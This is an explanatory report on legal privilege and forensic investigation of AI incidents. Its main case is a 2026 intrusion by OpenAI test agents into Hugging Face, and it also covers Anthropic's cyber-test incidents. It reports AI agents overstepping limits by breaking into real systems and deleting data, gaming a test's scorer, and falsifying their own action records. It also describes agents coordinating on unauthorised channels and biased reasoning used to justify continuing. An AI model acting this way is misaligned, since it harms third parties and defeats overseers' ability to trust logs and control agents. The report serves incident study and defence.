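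The most important recent decision in the other direction arose from a bribery scandal rather than a data breach. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had hired law firms to investigate its part in the scandal. A trial court ordered it to give the findings to investors who were suing, reasoning that the company had used the findings for business decisions. In October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, blocked that order. It held that privilege depends on whether a company sought legal advice, not on what it later did with the advice.

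This reasoning helps a developer whose lawyers investigate an incident themselves and whose managers then act on the findings. It helps less with a security contractor's report, because lawyers carried out FirstEnergy's investigations and the court did not have to decide whether a technical firm was really assisting the lawyers. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California, where OpenAI is based.

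Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) concludes that courts have increasingly weakened the protection of forensic reports but that companies can still obtain it. Debevoise, which directed the Capital One investigation, notes that a forensic firm that already knows a company's systems will respond faster, but its earlier work may make its report look like ordinary business. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to build relationships with outside experts before an incident has the same drawback. Debevoise suggests a separate contract, with a different scope, for the work after the incident. The Capital One case suggests that the new contract must change what the firm does, not just whom it reports to.

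Other countries have different rules. English and Australian courts protect documents that a company creates for litigation only if litigation was the dominant purpose. In 2025 an Australian court applied that standard to reports Deloitte had written for the health insurer Medibank after a breach, and refused to protect them. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* describes the decision as part of the same trend as Capital One and Clark Hill. In the European Commission's competition investigations, communications with a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged, which gives the company a further reason to hire outside counsel. A developer with users in many countries cannot assume that a report protected in one will stay confidential in another.

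### Running two investigations

Target's approach is the usual recommendation for companies that want both a frank technical inquiry and confidential legal advice. Suppose a developer's AI agent gets into another company's systems and deletes files. The developer's engineers and a security contractor investigate to repair the damage. They contain the agent, reconstruct its actions, find the cause and recommend changes. The developer pays the contractor from its engineering budget. Everyone who needs the report can read it, and the developer assumes that a court will eventually see it too.

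Meanwhile, outside counsel hires a different team, or at least different people under a separate contract, and pays them from the legal budget. These experts answer narrower questions, such as whether the agent reached data that triggers a duty to notify, or whether a plaintiff could argue that earlier warnings made the damage foreseeable. They report to counsel, who uses their answers to write legal advice for a few decision-makers. Debevoise advises keeping repair work out of this contract. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* also recommends giving managers separate updates that are not privileged, so they don't need the lawyers' documents.

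| Document | Likely protection in a US court |
|---|---|
| Server logs, transcripts and saved versions of the model | None, because they are existing records of fact |
| Repair team's timeline, root-cause report and recommendations | Little or none |
| Reports to regulators and public statements | None in practice |
| Emails between client and counsel, copied to the security contractor | Doubtful |
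| Expert's analysis of a specific legal question for counsel | Good, if few people receive it |
| Lawyers' interview notes | Good for the lawyers' impressions, none for the facts |
| Counsel's memo on liability and notification | Strong |

The weakness of this arrangement is that it gives the least protection to the root-cause report, the document outsiders most want to see. That may be a fair result for the public, but it gives a developer's lawyers a reason to discourage the repair team from writing one. Two teams also cost more and may compete for the same few engineers. Most of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed denied that the practice was common. One thought others had misread the Target case, and said the approach would not work unless an outside body, such as the card industry, required its own investigation.

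OpenAI's response in July partly resembled a two-track investigation, since CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers while METR and Redwood Research worked separately. But CrowdStrike also helped to identify security improvements, work that courts have often treated as ordinary business. If CrowdStrike wrote a report, OpenAI could not be sure of keeping it from a plaintiff.

### Side effects of putting lawyers in charge

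The best evidence on how confidentiality affects investigations comes from 69 interviews that researchers conducted between 2020 and 2022. They interviewed 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 people from the insurance industry and 5 others, including regulators. *Lessons Lost* and *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* both draw on these interviews and share three authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

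Of the 23 lawyers who answered detailed questions about their methods, none always encouraged the forensic firm to write a final report, and about half normally told it not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several participants attributed this to the Capital One decision. One lawyer used written reports in about three quarters of cases before the decision and in at most a quarter afterwards.

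When lawyers did ask for a report, they edited it closely. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a server vulnerable. Some lawyers asked for a written report mainly when the company had good security and had been unlucky. They avoided one when the findings were bad, so the incidents others could learn the most from were the least likely to be documented.

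Lawyers often kept contractors from putting security recommendations in writing, too. One lawyer explained that if a contractor recommended nine changes in writing and the client made only three, a plaintiff could point to the other six after the next breach. So lawyers had the contractor explain its advice aloud, or summarized it in a memo of their own. Forensic investigators said that the lawyers made mistakes when passing the advice on. They also pointed out that nobody can read thousands of network addresses over the phone, and that staff who hear a recommendation may leave before the company has carried it out.

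Lawyers' control could also slow the response. Some insisted on being copied on every email. They often limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers, so the employees who knew the systems best might have to leave the call after supplying a fact. One investigator warned that short-lived evidence could disappear while requests passed through counsel. The risk may be greater with AI agents because their logs have gaps.

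Insurers, which pay for many of these investigations, almost never received written findings. Lawyers briefed them by phone, and one insurance broker described lawyers who showed slides but would not allow screenshots. Insurers mostly accepted this because they would also have to pay if a leaked report helped a plaintiff win. Trout and colleagues fear the same will happen in AI insurance, and they recommend that insurers require or encourage a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. There is some precedent, as one lawyer in the earlier interviews recalled a foreign insurer that refused to pay until it saw the report, which the client then handed over.

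For these interviews, the researchers sought specialists in breach response and accepted recommendations from participants, so the proportions describe this group, not how common each practice is in general. Investigators had commercial reasons to resent lawyers who controlled their work, and lawyers had reasons to defend their own importance. The study did not measure whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches later. It also covered ordinary cyberattacks, so how lawyers handle incidents caused by an AI model remains largely unstudied.

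### Does candor need confidentiality?

Lawyers defend these practices by arguing that people speak more frankly in private. An engineer who may have to explain an email to a jury will write more cautiously. Investigators also need to be able to propose theories that turn out to be wrong without a plaintiff later presenting a discarded theory as an admission. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* adds that unprotected documents can make it harder to settle later cases with regulators or private plaintiffs on good terms. Better settlement terms benefit the client, but not necessarily anyone else.

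The interviews partly support this defense. Companies appear to have written less after Capital One because they trusted privilege less. If so, the side effects come largely from uncertainty about confidentiality, and ordering one company to disclose its report may discourage others from commissioning their own.

Evidence from security assessments commissioned before any breach points the other way. These assessments get very little protection, yet most participants thought that companies kept commissioning them because the benefit of finding weaknesses outweighed the legal risk. Lawyers did tone some of them down. A lack of confidentiality evidently reduces candor but does not eliminate it, especially when a company needs the information to protect itself. An AI developer that wants to keep using a model has a similar need to know why it misbehaved.

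Schwarcz and colleagues propose a stronger privilege. It would cover the response to a cyber incident whether or not a lawyer was in charge, and a company could share its findings with insurers and regulators without losing protection against plaintiffs. In exchange, companies would have to disclose more about serious incidents and preserve the forensic evidence so that regulators and plaintiffs could analyze it themselves.

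The exchange might suit AI incidents fairly well, since a developer can hand over copies of transcripts without revealing its experts' opinions. But outsiders would need considerable skill and computing power to analyze a large set of transcripts, and might also need access to the model. Transcripts can also contain stolen credentials, private data or methods of attack, so a court would have to restrict who could see them.

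## How do security contractors tell whether an attacker was involved?

Security contractors work from traces such as commands run on a machine, logins at odd hours, missing files and connections to unfamiliar addresses. A criminal, a customer misusing a model, a model acting on its own and a badly configured system can all leave very similar traces. On July 20, 2026, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The report was accurate but did not establish who, if anyone, had sent the agent. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had been taking a test.

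### Four explanations

An outside attacker breaks in deliberately. A customer who misuses a model has an account with the developer but uses the model for harmful work. A model acts on its own when it takes harmful steps that nobody asked for. A fault or misconfiguration causes damage without any person or model trying to cause it.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
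| Outside attacker | Entry from an unfamiliar address; malware or servers known from other attacks; attempts to sell or ransom stolen data | Every action matches one of the developer's own model runs |
| Customer misusing the model | Prompts that request the harmful work, openly or in disguise; activity that stops when the developer bans the account | No customer had access to the model; the prompts asked for something harmless |
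| Model acting on its own | Transcripts in which the model chooses the harmful step itself; activity that starts and stops with its runs; a target that would help with its assigned task | Instructions from a person, either in the prompt or planted in something the model read |
| Fault or misconfiguration | A wrong setting or recent change that produces the same result by itself; harm that stops once staff correct it | New administrator accounts, stolen credentials or deliberately deleted records |

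An attacker misusing a model and a model acting on its own can look identical to the victim, because the model carries out the attack in both cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes human operators who presented tasks to its model Claude as routine technical requests, and Claude carried out parts of the attack without seeing the wider purpose. The victims' logs would record what Claude did, but the clearest evidence of the operators' role would be their prompts, which a victim does not have. A contractor working for the victim may therefore need the developer's help to tell whether an attacker was involved.

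In the July case, only a few OpenAI staff could use the model behind most of the activity. That made customer misuse very unlikely, but Hugging Face could not have known this while investigating alone.

An incident can also look like a fault at first. On July 4, heavy activity by models under test knocked out OpenAI's copy of the package tool Artifactory. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorized administrator account and other changes that a simple outage would not explain. They correctly concluded that something had taken control of the system. But OpenAI concedes that its detection and response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the models' communication with one another, and cyber testing resumed on July 7.

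More than one explanation of an incident can be true. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that the July incident was mainly a failure of ordinary security, because OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared component with network access. Poor isolation explains how the models could get out but not why they tried, so a contractor who found the design flaw would still have to explain the models' behavior. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) recommends separating three questions: what the models did, what the surrounding system allowed and what Hugging Face confirmed.

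### Preserving the records

Responders need to copy evidence before they repair anything, because rebuilding a machine can erase the traces on it, and they have to do this in the same few hours they have to contain the incident. When OpenAI took the damaged Artifactory system offline on July 5, it preserved the system's storage. In the first hours of July 20, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the models had used to pass messages. Each account and repository could help show which run did what, so an investigator would want it copied, and the time recorded, before anyone removed or disabled it.

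Hugging Face's most useful evidence was some of the models' own logs, which the company recovered while stopping the attack. The logs were on someone else's machine, in an application on Modal that the models had used as a base. Victims of ordinary break-ins rarely obtain the intruder's records.

### Building the timeline

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions, which the company grouped into about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. The actions spanned about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. The intruder was inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half of those days, according to a company passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's records support the shorter figure, since they date the first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging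 Face machine to 04:38 on July 11.

In a summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says its staff used the recovered logs to work out which commands the agents had run, then compared them with records from its own platform. The comparison matters because an intruder's log may be incomplete or false. If the log shows a command and the target machine recorded its effect moments later, an investigator can be fairly confident that the command ran.

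The total is a minimum because it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and its staff deciphered most but not all of the agents' encrypted material. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. Failed attempts are still worth keeping in a timeline because they show what an intruder was looking for, but they make the work much longer. Hugging Face warned that AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

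### Comparing the traces with known attacks

Contractors keep records of the tools, servers and habits of criminal and state groups, and they look for matches in a new case. This can identify an attacker quickly if the group has reused its malware. It is less helpful with an AI agent that writes new tools as it goes.

The July intrusion was broadly conventional. The agents got in through a service that processed outside data, collected credentials and used them to move to other machines. Elastic, a security company, called the path familiar and wrote that its detection rules already covered such behavior. Elastic sells those rules, but its description fits Hugging Face's account. The familiar pattern would help a defender notice the break-in but not identify who was responsible, because a person, a hired AI agent and a model under test could all take the same route.

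Hugging Face came close to the answer. In its July 16 notice, it wrote that the agents appeared to be using software built for security research. But it could not tell whether the underlying model was a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or one that anyone could download. The target was another clue, because a thief with production credentials would normally want something more valuable than five datasets apparently connected with cybersecurity tests.

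### Finding how far access reached

A contractor has to distinguish between what an intruder could have reached and what the intruder accessed. Stolen credentials may give access to thousands of files, most of which the intruder never opens. The company must replace the passwords and keys that the intruder could have reached, while what the intruder accessed helps determine whom the company must notify.

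In the July case, the models ran commands on 41 of the production machines that handled Hugging Face's datasets and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials for the company's private network, code repositories and internal messaging. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, the customer records they read contained only technical data about search queries.

Software companies must also check whether an intruder altered anything they distribute, because a compromised update could harm their users. Hugging Face reported on July 16 that its published packages and software images were clean. OpenAI later reported that the models had modified a private code repository on July 13 and proposed a change there. This does not contradict Hugging Face's statement, which covered only published software, because the change never reached a release.

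### Matching the two companies' evidence

By July 20, OpenAI and Hugging Face were each investigating an incident without knowing that it was the same one. Three matches connected them.

The first piece of evidence was the pair of credentials that OpenAI found among its models' stored files and that Hugging Face had already replaced. According to OpenAI's report, this showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. More than one intruder can steal the same credential, especially if someone has left it in public view.

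The second match was the address of OpenAI's internal Artifactory system, which Hugging Face told OpenAI had appeared in its evidence. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to mention that system. Four days earlier, Hugging Face had not known which model was behind the attack, so either it had not yet found the address or nobody had connected it with OpenAI.

The third match was the outside account where OpenAI's models had stored those files. The same account appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Together, the three matches made coincidence very unlikely.

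The matches traced the intrusion to OpenAI's test environment, but they did not by themselves rule out an outside attacker. A criminal who had broken into OpenAI and used its machines to attack Hugging Face could have left the same credentials, server name and account. The evidence against that possibility is in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues could read the models' reasoning as the models found one another and joined the attack, and it showed that models had decided to carry out the intrusion.

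Neither company could have made the match from its own records. The discovery also depended on luck, because OpenAI was trying to warn Hugging Face about exposed credentials, not to find out whether OpenAI itself had caused the breach. A contractor working for only one company would have needed permission to share server names and account details with the other, and the client's lawyers might have been reluctant to give it.

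### Testing the developer's account

A contractor should check a developer's explanation against records the developer does not control, such as Hugging Face's platform logs. The models also left a good deal of evidence in public.

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, noticed two public repositories that the agents were using to exchange material during the incident. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* reports that the company cataloged 547 objects and retrieved 510 of them, including the agents' tools and stolen files. Because HiddenLayer collected these itself, they can be used to check both companies' accounts.

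Another group found much more in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by researchers from several organizations, describes more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that they reassembled from public web links. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched what it had found during its own response and said that it duplicated items it already knew about. But it had not known about these links, which had stayed online for over two months. The discovery supports Hugging Face's reconstruction, but it also shows that an internal team and hired specialists had missed some copies of the evidence.

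The links contained Hugging Face credentials, so for a time anyone who came across the links could have taken them. Hugging Face told the researchers that it had revoked all the keys in July. A contractor would still want to check for logins with those keys between the theft and the revocation, because a human intruder could have used them too, even if a model caused the incident.

Some claims in OpenAI's report are worth testing in the same way. For example, OpenAI says that on May 26, during unrelated work, its models used publicly exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, and that it has no evidence connecting this with the July break-in. Hugging Face could check this by searching its May logs for the accounts, addresses and tools that appeared in July.

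### Axios and TanStack

In OpenAI's two supply-chain incidents of spring 2026, attackers had planted malicious code in software that many companies used. Others had already identified the attacks, so OpenAI and its contractors knew that an attacker was involved. They had to find out what the malicious code had reached inside the company.

The first incident involved Axios, a software library unrelated to the news site. Attackers took over its maintainer's account and released two malicious versions, and Google's threat researchers attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026). Many other organizations were exposed. The security firm Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines, SecurityWeek reported.

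On March 31, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the poisoned versions. The job had access to the certificate that Apple computers use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malicious code probably did not steal the certificate, given when the code ran and when the certificate became available to the job. Because this was an inference, OpenAI sensibly treated the certificate as stolen and replaced it.

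OpenAI also reviewed every use of the certificate to get software approved by Apple and found nothing unexpected. It checked its published apps for unauthorized changes and found none. These checks are more reassuring than finding no suspicious entries in the job's own log, because they test for the consequences of a theft.

OpenAI named a misconfiguration as the root cause. The job accepted whichever version of a component carried a certain label, instead of one fixed version, and used new releases without a waiting period. The Axios incident therefore involved both an outside attacker and a configuration fault. Blaming only the attacker would have left the weakness in place, and blaming only the configuration could have led the company to skip the search for stolen material.

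In the TanStack attack in May, by contrast, OpenAI confirmed that the malicious code had stolen some credentials. The activity it saw matched public descriptions of the malware. The affected repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on all the main desktop and phone systems, so the company replaced those too. It found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no sign that the attackers had come back.

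After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that would have blocked the TanStack download, but the two employees' devices that the malware infected had not yet received them. A contractor who asks only how the attacker got in might miss that a company had not finished its repairs from a previous incident.

After both the Axios and TanStack incidents, OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm that it did not name. OpenAI did not say in either notice which conclusions came from the firm, so readers can't tell whether the firm established that the certificates were probably safe or reviewed OpenAI's reasoning afterwards. A finding of "no evidence" of misuse also depends on how far back the records go and how much they cover.

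### Why AI makes the evidence harder to read

Ordinary forensic work can usually show which command ran. With an AI system, investigators also need the prompt that led to it, which they may not have. Hugging Face recovered thousands of the agents' actions but had to infer their purpose. The provider of a commercial model may have the attacker's prompts, but if the attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, nobody else may ever see them.

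A model can respond differently to the same input, so a harmless response on a later run would not rule out a harmful one during the incident. Contractors can run the model repeatedly to estimate how often it behaves in a certain way, but they can only establish what it did during the incident from records made at the time.

Those records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that models had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different things, since a log can accurately copy a misleading transcript. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims, and the difference remains unresolved.

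A contractor should look for a second record of any important action, preferably on a machine that the model could not alter. If a transcript shows a harmless command but network records show a large transfer at the same moment, the network records deserve more weight.

Investigators can also misjudge how many actors were involved when separate episodes share the same traces. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found material that earlier runs had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. An investigator who saw the same stolen key in both episodes might reasonably have blamed a single intruder. To tell the episodes apart, OpenAI needed to know which model was running, in which test and when.

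### What developers should log

NIST's current guide to incident response, SP 800-61r3, dates from April 2025 and covers cybersecurity in general. It recommends that organizations produce logs that staff can monitor continuously, and preserve the data they collect during an incident so that investigators can show where each record came from and that nobody has changed it. The guide does not list the records specific to AI systems. The AI incident response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, calls for records of prompts, model activity and the tools a model uses, though neither document is binding.

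The July case suggests that each action should also carry an identifier for the run and the exact model version, so that investigators can tell one model's work from another's. Each run should have its own credentials where possible. OpenAI had given many runs the same Artifactory credential, and a login with a shared credential does not show which run used it. Developers should also send copies of their logs to a system that the models cannot reach.

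To extend its monitoring, OpenAI plans to keep a common baseline of identity and network records across its research systems and put more sensors on individual machines. It is also expanding its automated review of models' written reasoning and tool use to cover training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this review would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

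Fuller logs are riskier to keep because they contain private data and credentials that the next intruder could steal. Detailed records of internal tests are easier to justify than records of every customer's conversation, because tests involve less private data and may run with some safeguards switched off, as in July.

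## How do outside investigators find out why a model misbehaved?

Once a security contractor has traced the intruder's path in an ordinary break-in, the client knows most of what it needs to. It can close the way in, and the intruder's motive, usually money or espionage, rarely affects the repair. When the intruder is the developer's own model, closing the way in protects only that system. The same model may do something similar in another test or while working for a customer, and so may later models with similar training. To prevent that, the developer has to know why the model did it, which server logs can't show.

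Different causes can produce the same harmful action. The model may have misread its task or taken a real system for a simulated one. The prompt may have left out a limit that its author thought obvious, or training may have rewarded the model for getting results by any means. A developer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, but retraining a model is slow and expensive, so a wrong diagnosis can waste a lot of money and leave the problem in place.

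*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of diagnosis "model forensics". It argues that a bad action does not by itself show misalignment, in the sense of a model knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. It reports that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behavior, they have mostly found benign explanations. That is a good reason to investigate before assuming the worst. But developers would prefer a benign explanation, so an investigator has to test it as hard as any other.

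### METR's proposal

METR published a proposal for such investigations on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The proposal concerns models' "propensities", meaning what they tend to do rather than what they can do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to systematically record cases in which AI agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. METR had already documented 44 such cases at major developers in a May 2026 report.

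Some of METR's questions are about the behavior itself. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards on. They should also find out how the models' reasoning changed during the incident, whether the models deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The remaining questions are about where the behavior came from. Many developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

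This requires much more access than outsiders usually get. METR and Redwood Research had only part of that access in the investigation they began at OpenAI the next day.

| Access METR wants | Purpose | What METR and Redwood had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | See whether the behavior recurs in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for analysis, but not the main model |
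| Complete transcripts or test environments | Reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts |
| Staff interviews | Learn what the records mean and what the developer's own researchers think | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data | Count similar incidents during training | Not part of the investigation |
| Retraining with some of the data removed | Find out which data influenced the behavior | Not part of the investigation |

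METR treats retraining, the most expensive item, as an extra for especially thorough investigations. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was a narrower investigation.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Six of their seven questions resembled ones in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the hacking test, ExploitGym, had contributed.

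The investigators worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of a "message board" that the agents had improvised on an internal system to communicate, without OpenAI's authorization. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from it, many of them fragments of files. Reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

The other set consisted of transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This made it hard to judge how typical the attackers were, because the sample left out agents that read the messages and did nothing. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two batches overlapped and together came to about 1,300 transcripts, many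 of them millions of words or word fragments long.

The extra visits let the investigators correct some mistakes. For example, they had assumed that a term in the messages referred to a phase of a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was usually the name of an agent that had organized much of the other agents' work.

Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, to search the transcripts and messages for patterns. This took about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

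They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behavior, and had given it the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

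OpenAI had reported that its models broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks in ExploitGym were unintentionally impossible to complete as specified. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the expected answers. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to also examine how they got those answers. They were looking for records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, that might show how to fool it.

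The agents broke into another company to get around such a check, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not used one. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

No person had told the agents to carry out the attack. The prompt instructed each agent to use one specified weakness in its target and warned that other approaches would fail. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. They explained that the research would help the whole group and that they wanted to help their "peers". Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test because the results would be useful to others. The group also had something like a management. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work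 that originated with it.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In every case the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people, so the behavior looks more like cheating on a test than a plot against human oversight. This is only modestly reassuring, because a false record can mislead people even if the agent meant only to fool the scorer.

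### How strong is the evidence?

The number of agents is fairly reliable. To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators could read a little over 90% of the activity. OpenAI also estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages sent through the same software. Agents exchanged some material elsewhere, but missing data on this scale would not change the findings much.

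The motive is harder to establish, because models do not always write down everything that influences them. The agents' messages to one another support the investigators' explanation, since they give the same reasons. The agents' conduct also fits, because agents whose only goal was to get answers had little need to attack anyone once they could generate answers themselves. A natural test would be to run the model again with only solvable tasks, or to tell it exactly how the scorer works, but Wijk and colleagues could do neither without the main model.

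Another problem is that some actions in the transcripts were falsified. Those the investigators found were obvious experiments, but subtler falsifications would be harder to notice. Most of the evidence about motive is in the agents' written reasoning, and it helps that they showed little interest in disguising it. In an October 6 post, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record what AI agents do as security-critical infrastructure.

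The most troubling limit is the reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues reported that the model made errors they did not catch for some time, and that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They worried that it might have described the agents' deception too charitably or made their coordination look more impressive than it was. They did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have.

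This weakens the findings on motive and concealment more than the counts, because a count can be repeated, while an explanation of why hundreds of agents acted as they did depends on which passages the model chose and how it summarized them. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have been unwilling to let confidential transcripts leave its systems. The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, but there wasn't enough time for a person to work through a thousand very long transcripts.

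### What the investigation left unexplained

The agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behavior arose in training, how to correct it, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The report therefore explains what triggered the agents' behavior much better than why they responded as they did. Impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for a way to cheat, but not why hundreds of them joined a break-in that many had described as wrong.

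Some leads looked promising. One researcher observed that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might have led them to treat messages on the board as instructions. OpenAI had also disclosed at the Black Hat conference that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. If training rewarded agents for work they finished with help from these boards, it may have taught them to look for such help. Searching the training records could show how often this happened and whether it became more common. METR had asked for this sort of access.

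Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the behavior behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI developers with the same access as employees. It has an interest in the idea because it is trying to become such an evaluator. Still, an investigator who could run saved versions of a model from different stages of training would have a much better chance of finding out when a tendency appeared.

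It is also unexplained why a large share of the agents, including the main organizers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Because the agents stopped, nobody knows what they would have done with what they had learned.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic still had the models, so it could do what the investigators at OpenAI could not. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, added a fourth case and tried to explain the models' behavior.

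Preparing for an outside investigation improved Anthropic's own search before METR had examined anything. The July search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that it should have included. Anthropic's staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and they found the fourth incident, from January, among the missed transcripts. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

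One outside partner had built all four tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is normal for such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts and stopped when it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic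 has examined that case only briefly.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that description and acknowledged that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

Its conclusion changed partly because of resampling, a method in which researchers return to a chosen point in a transcript and have the model continue from there many times. They can also change what the model sees at that point and compare how often it goes on to do harm. The results differed considerably between the three incidents.

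| Model | What the original transcript suggested | What resampling added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It attacked because it thought the internet was simulated | Clearer signs of a real system made little difference to its actions; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | It stopped once it understood that the systems were real | It usually carried on with the attack, so the original outcome may have been lucky |
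| Claude Opus 4.7 | It knew the company was real but assumed the test allowed the attack | It attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized it |

Without the reruns, the internal research model would have looked like the reassuring case, because it noticed its mistake and stopped. The results also suggest that specifying the permitted targets in the prompt might well have prevented Opus 4.7's attack, but that relying on this with Mythos 5 would be risky.

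Anthropic also tested Mythos 5's explanation in other ways. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the transcript, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. In follow-up questioning, the model admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Studies of its internal activity gave weak evidence that its written statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. None of these tests is conclusive, but together they are strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding.

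The company concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and shown "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It considered these more severe versions of problems it had seen before. It found no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence, unlike in the OpenAI case.

Anthropic then looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in training data and models going back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning. If training had directly rewarded the habit, these examples might have become more frequent as training went on, but they did not. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced the problem without showing what had caused it, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

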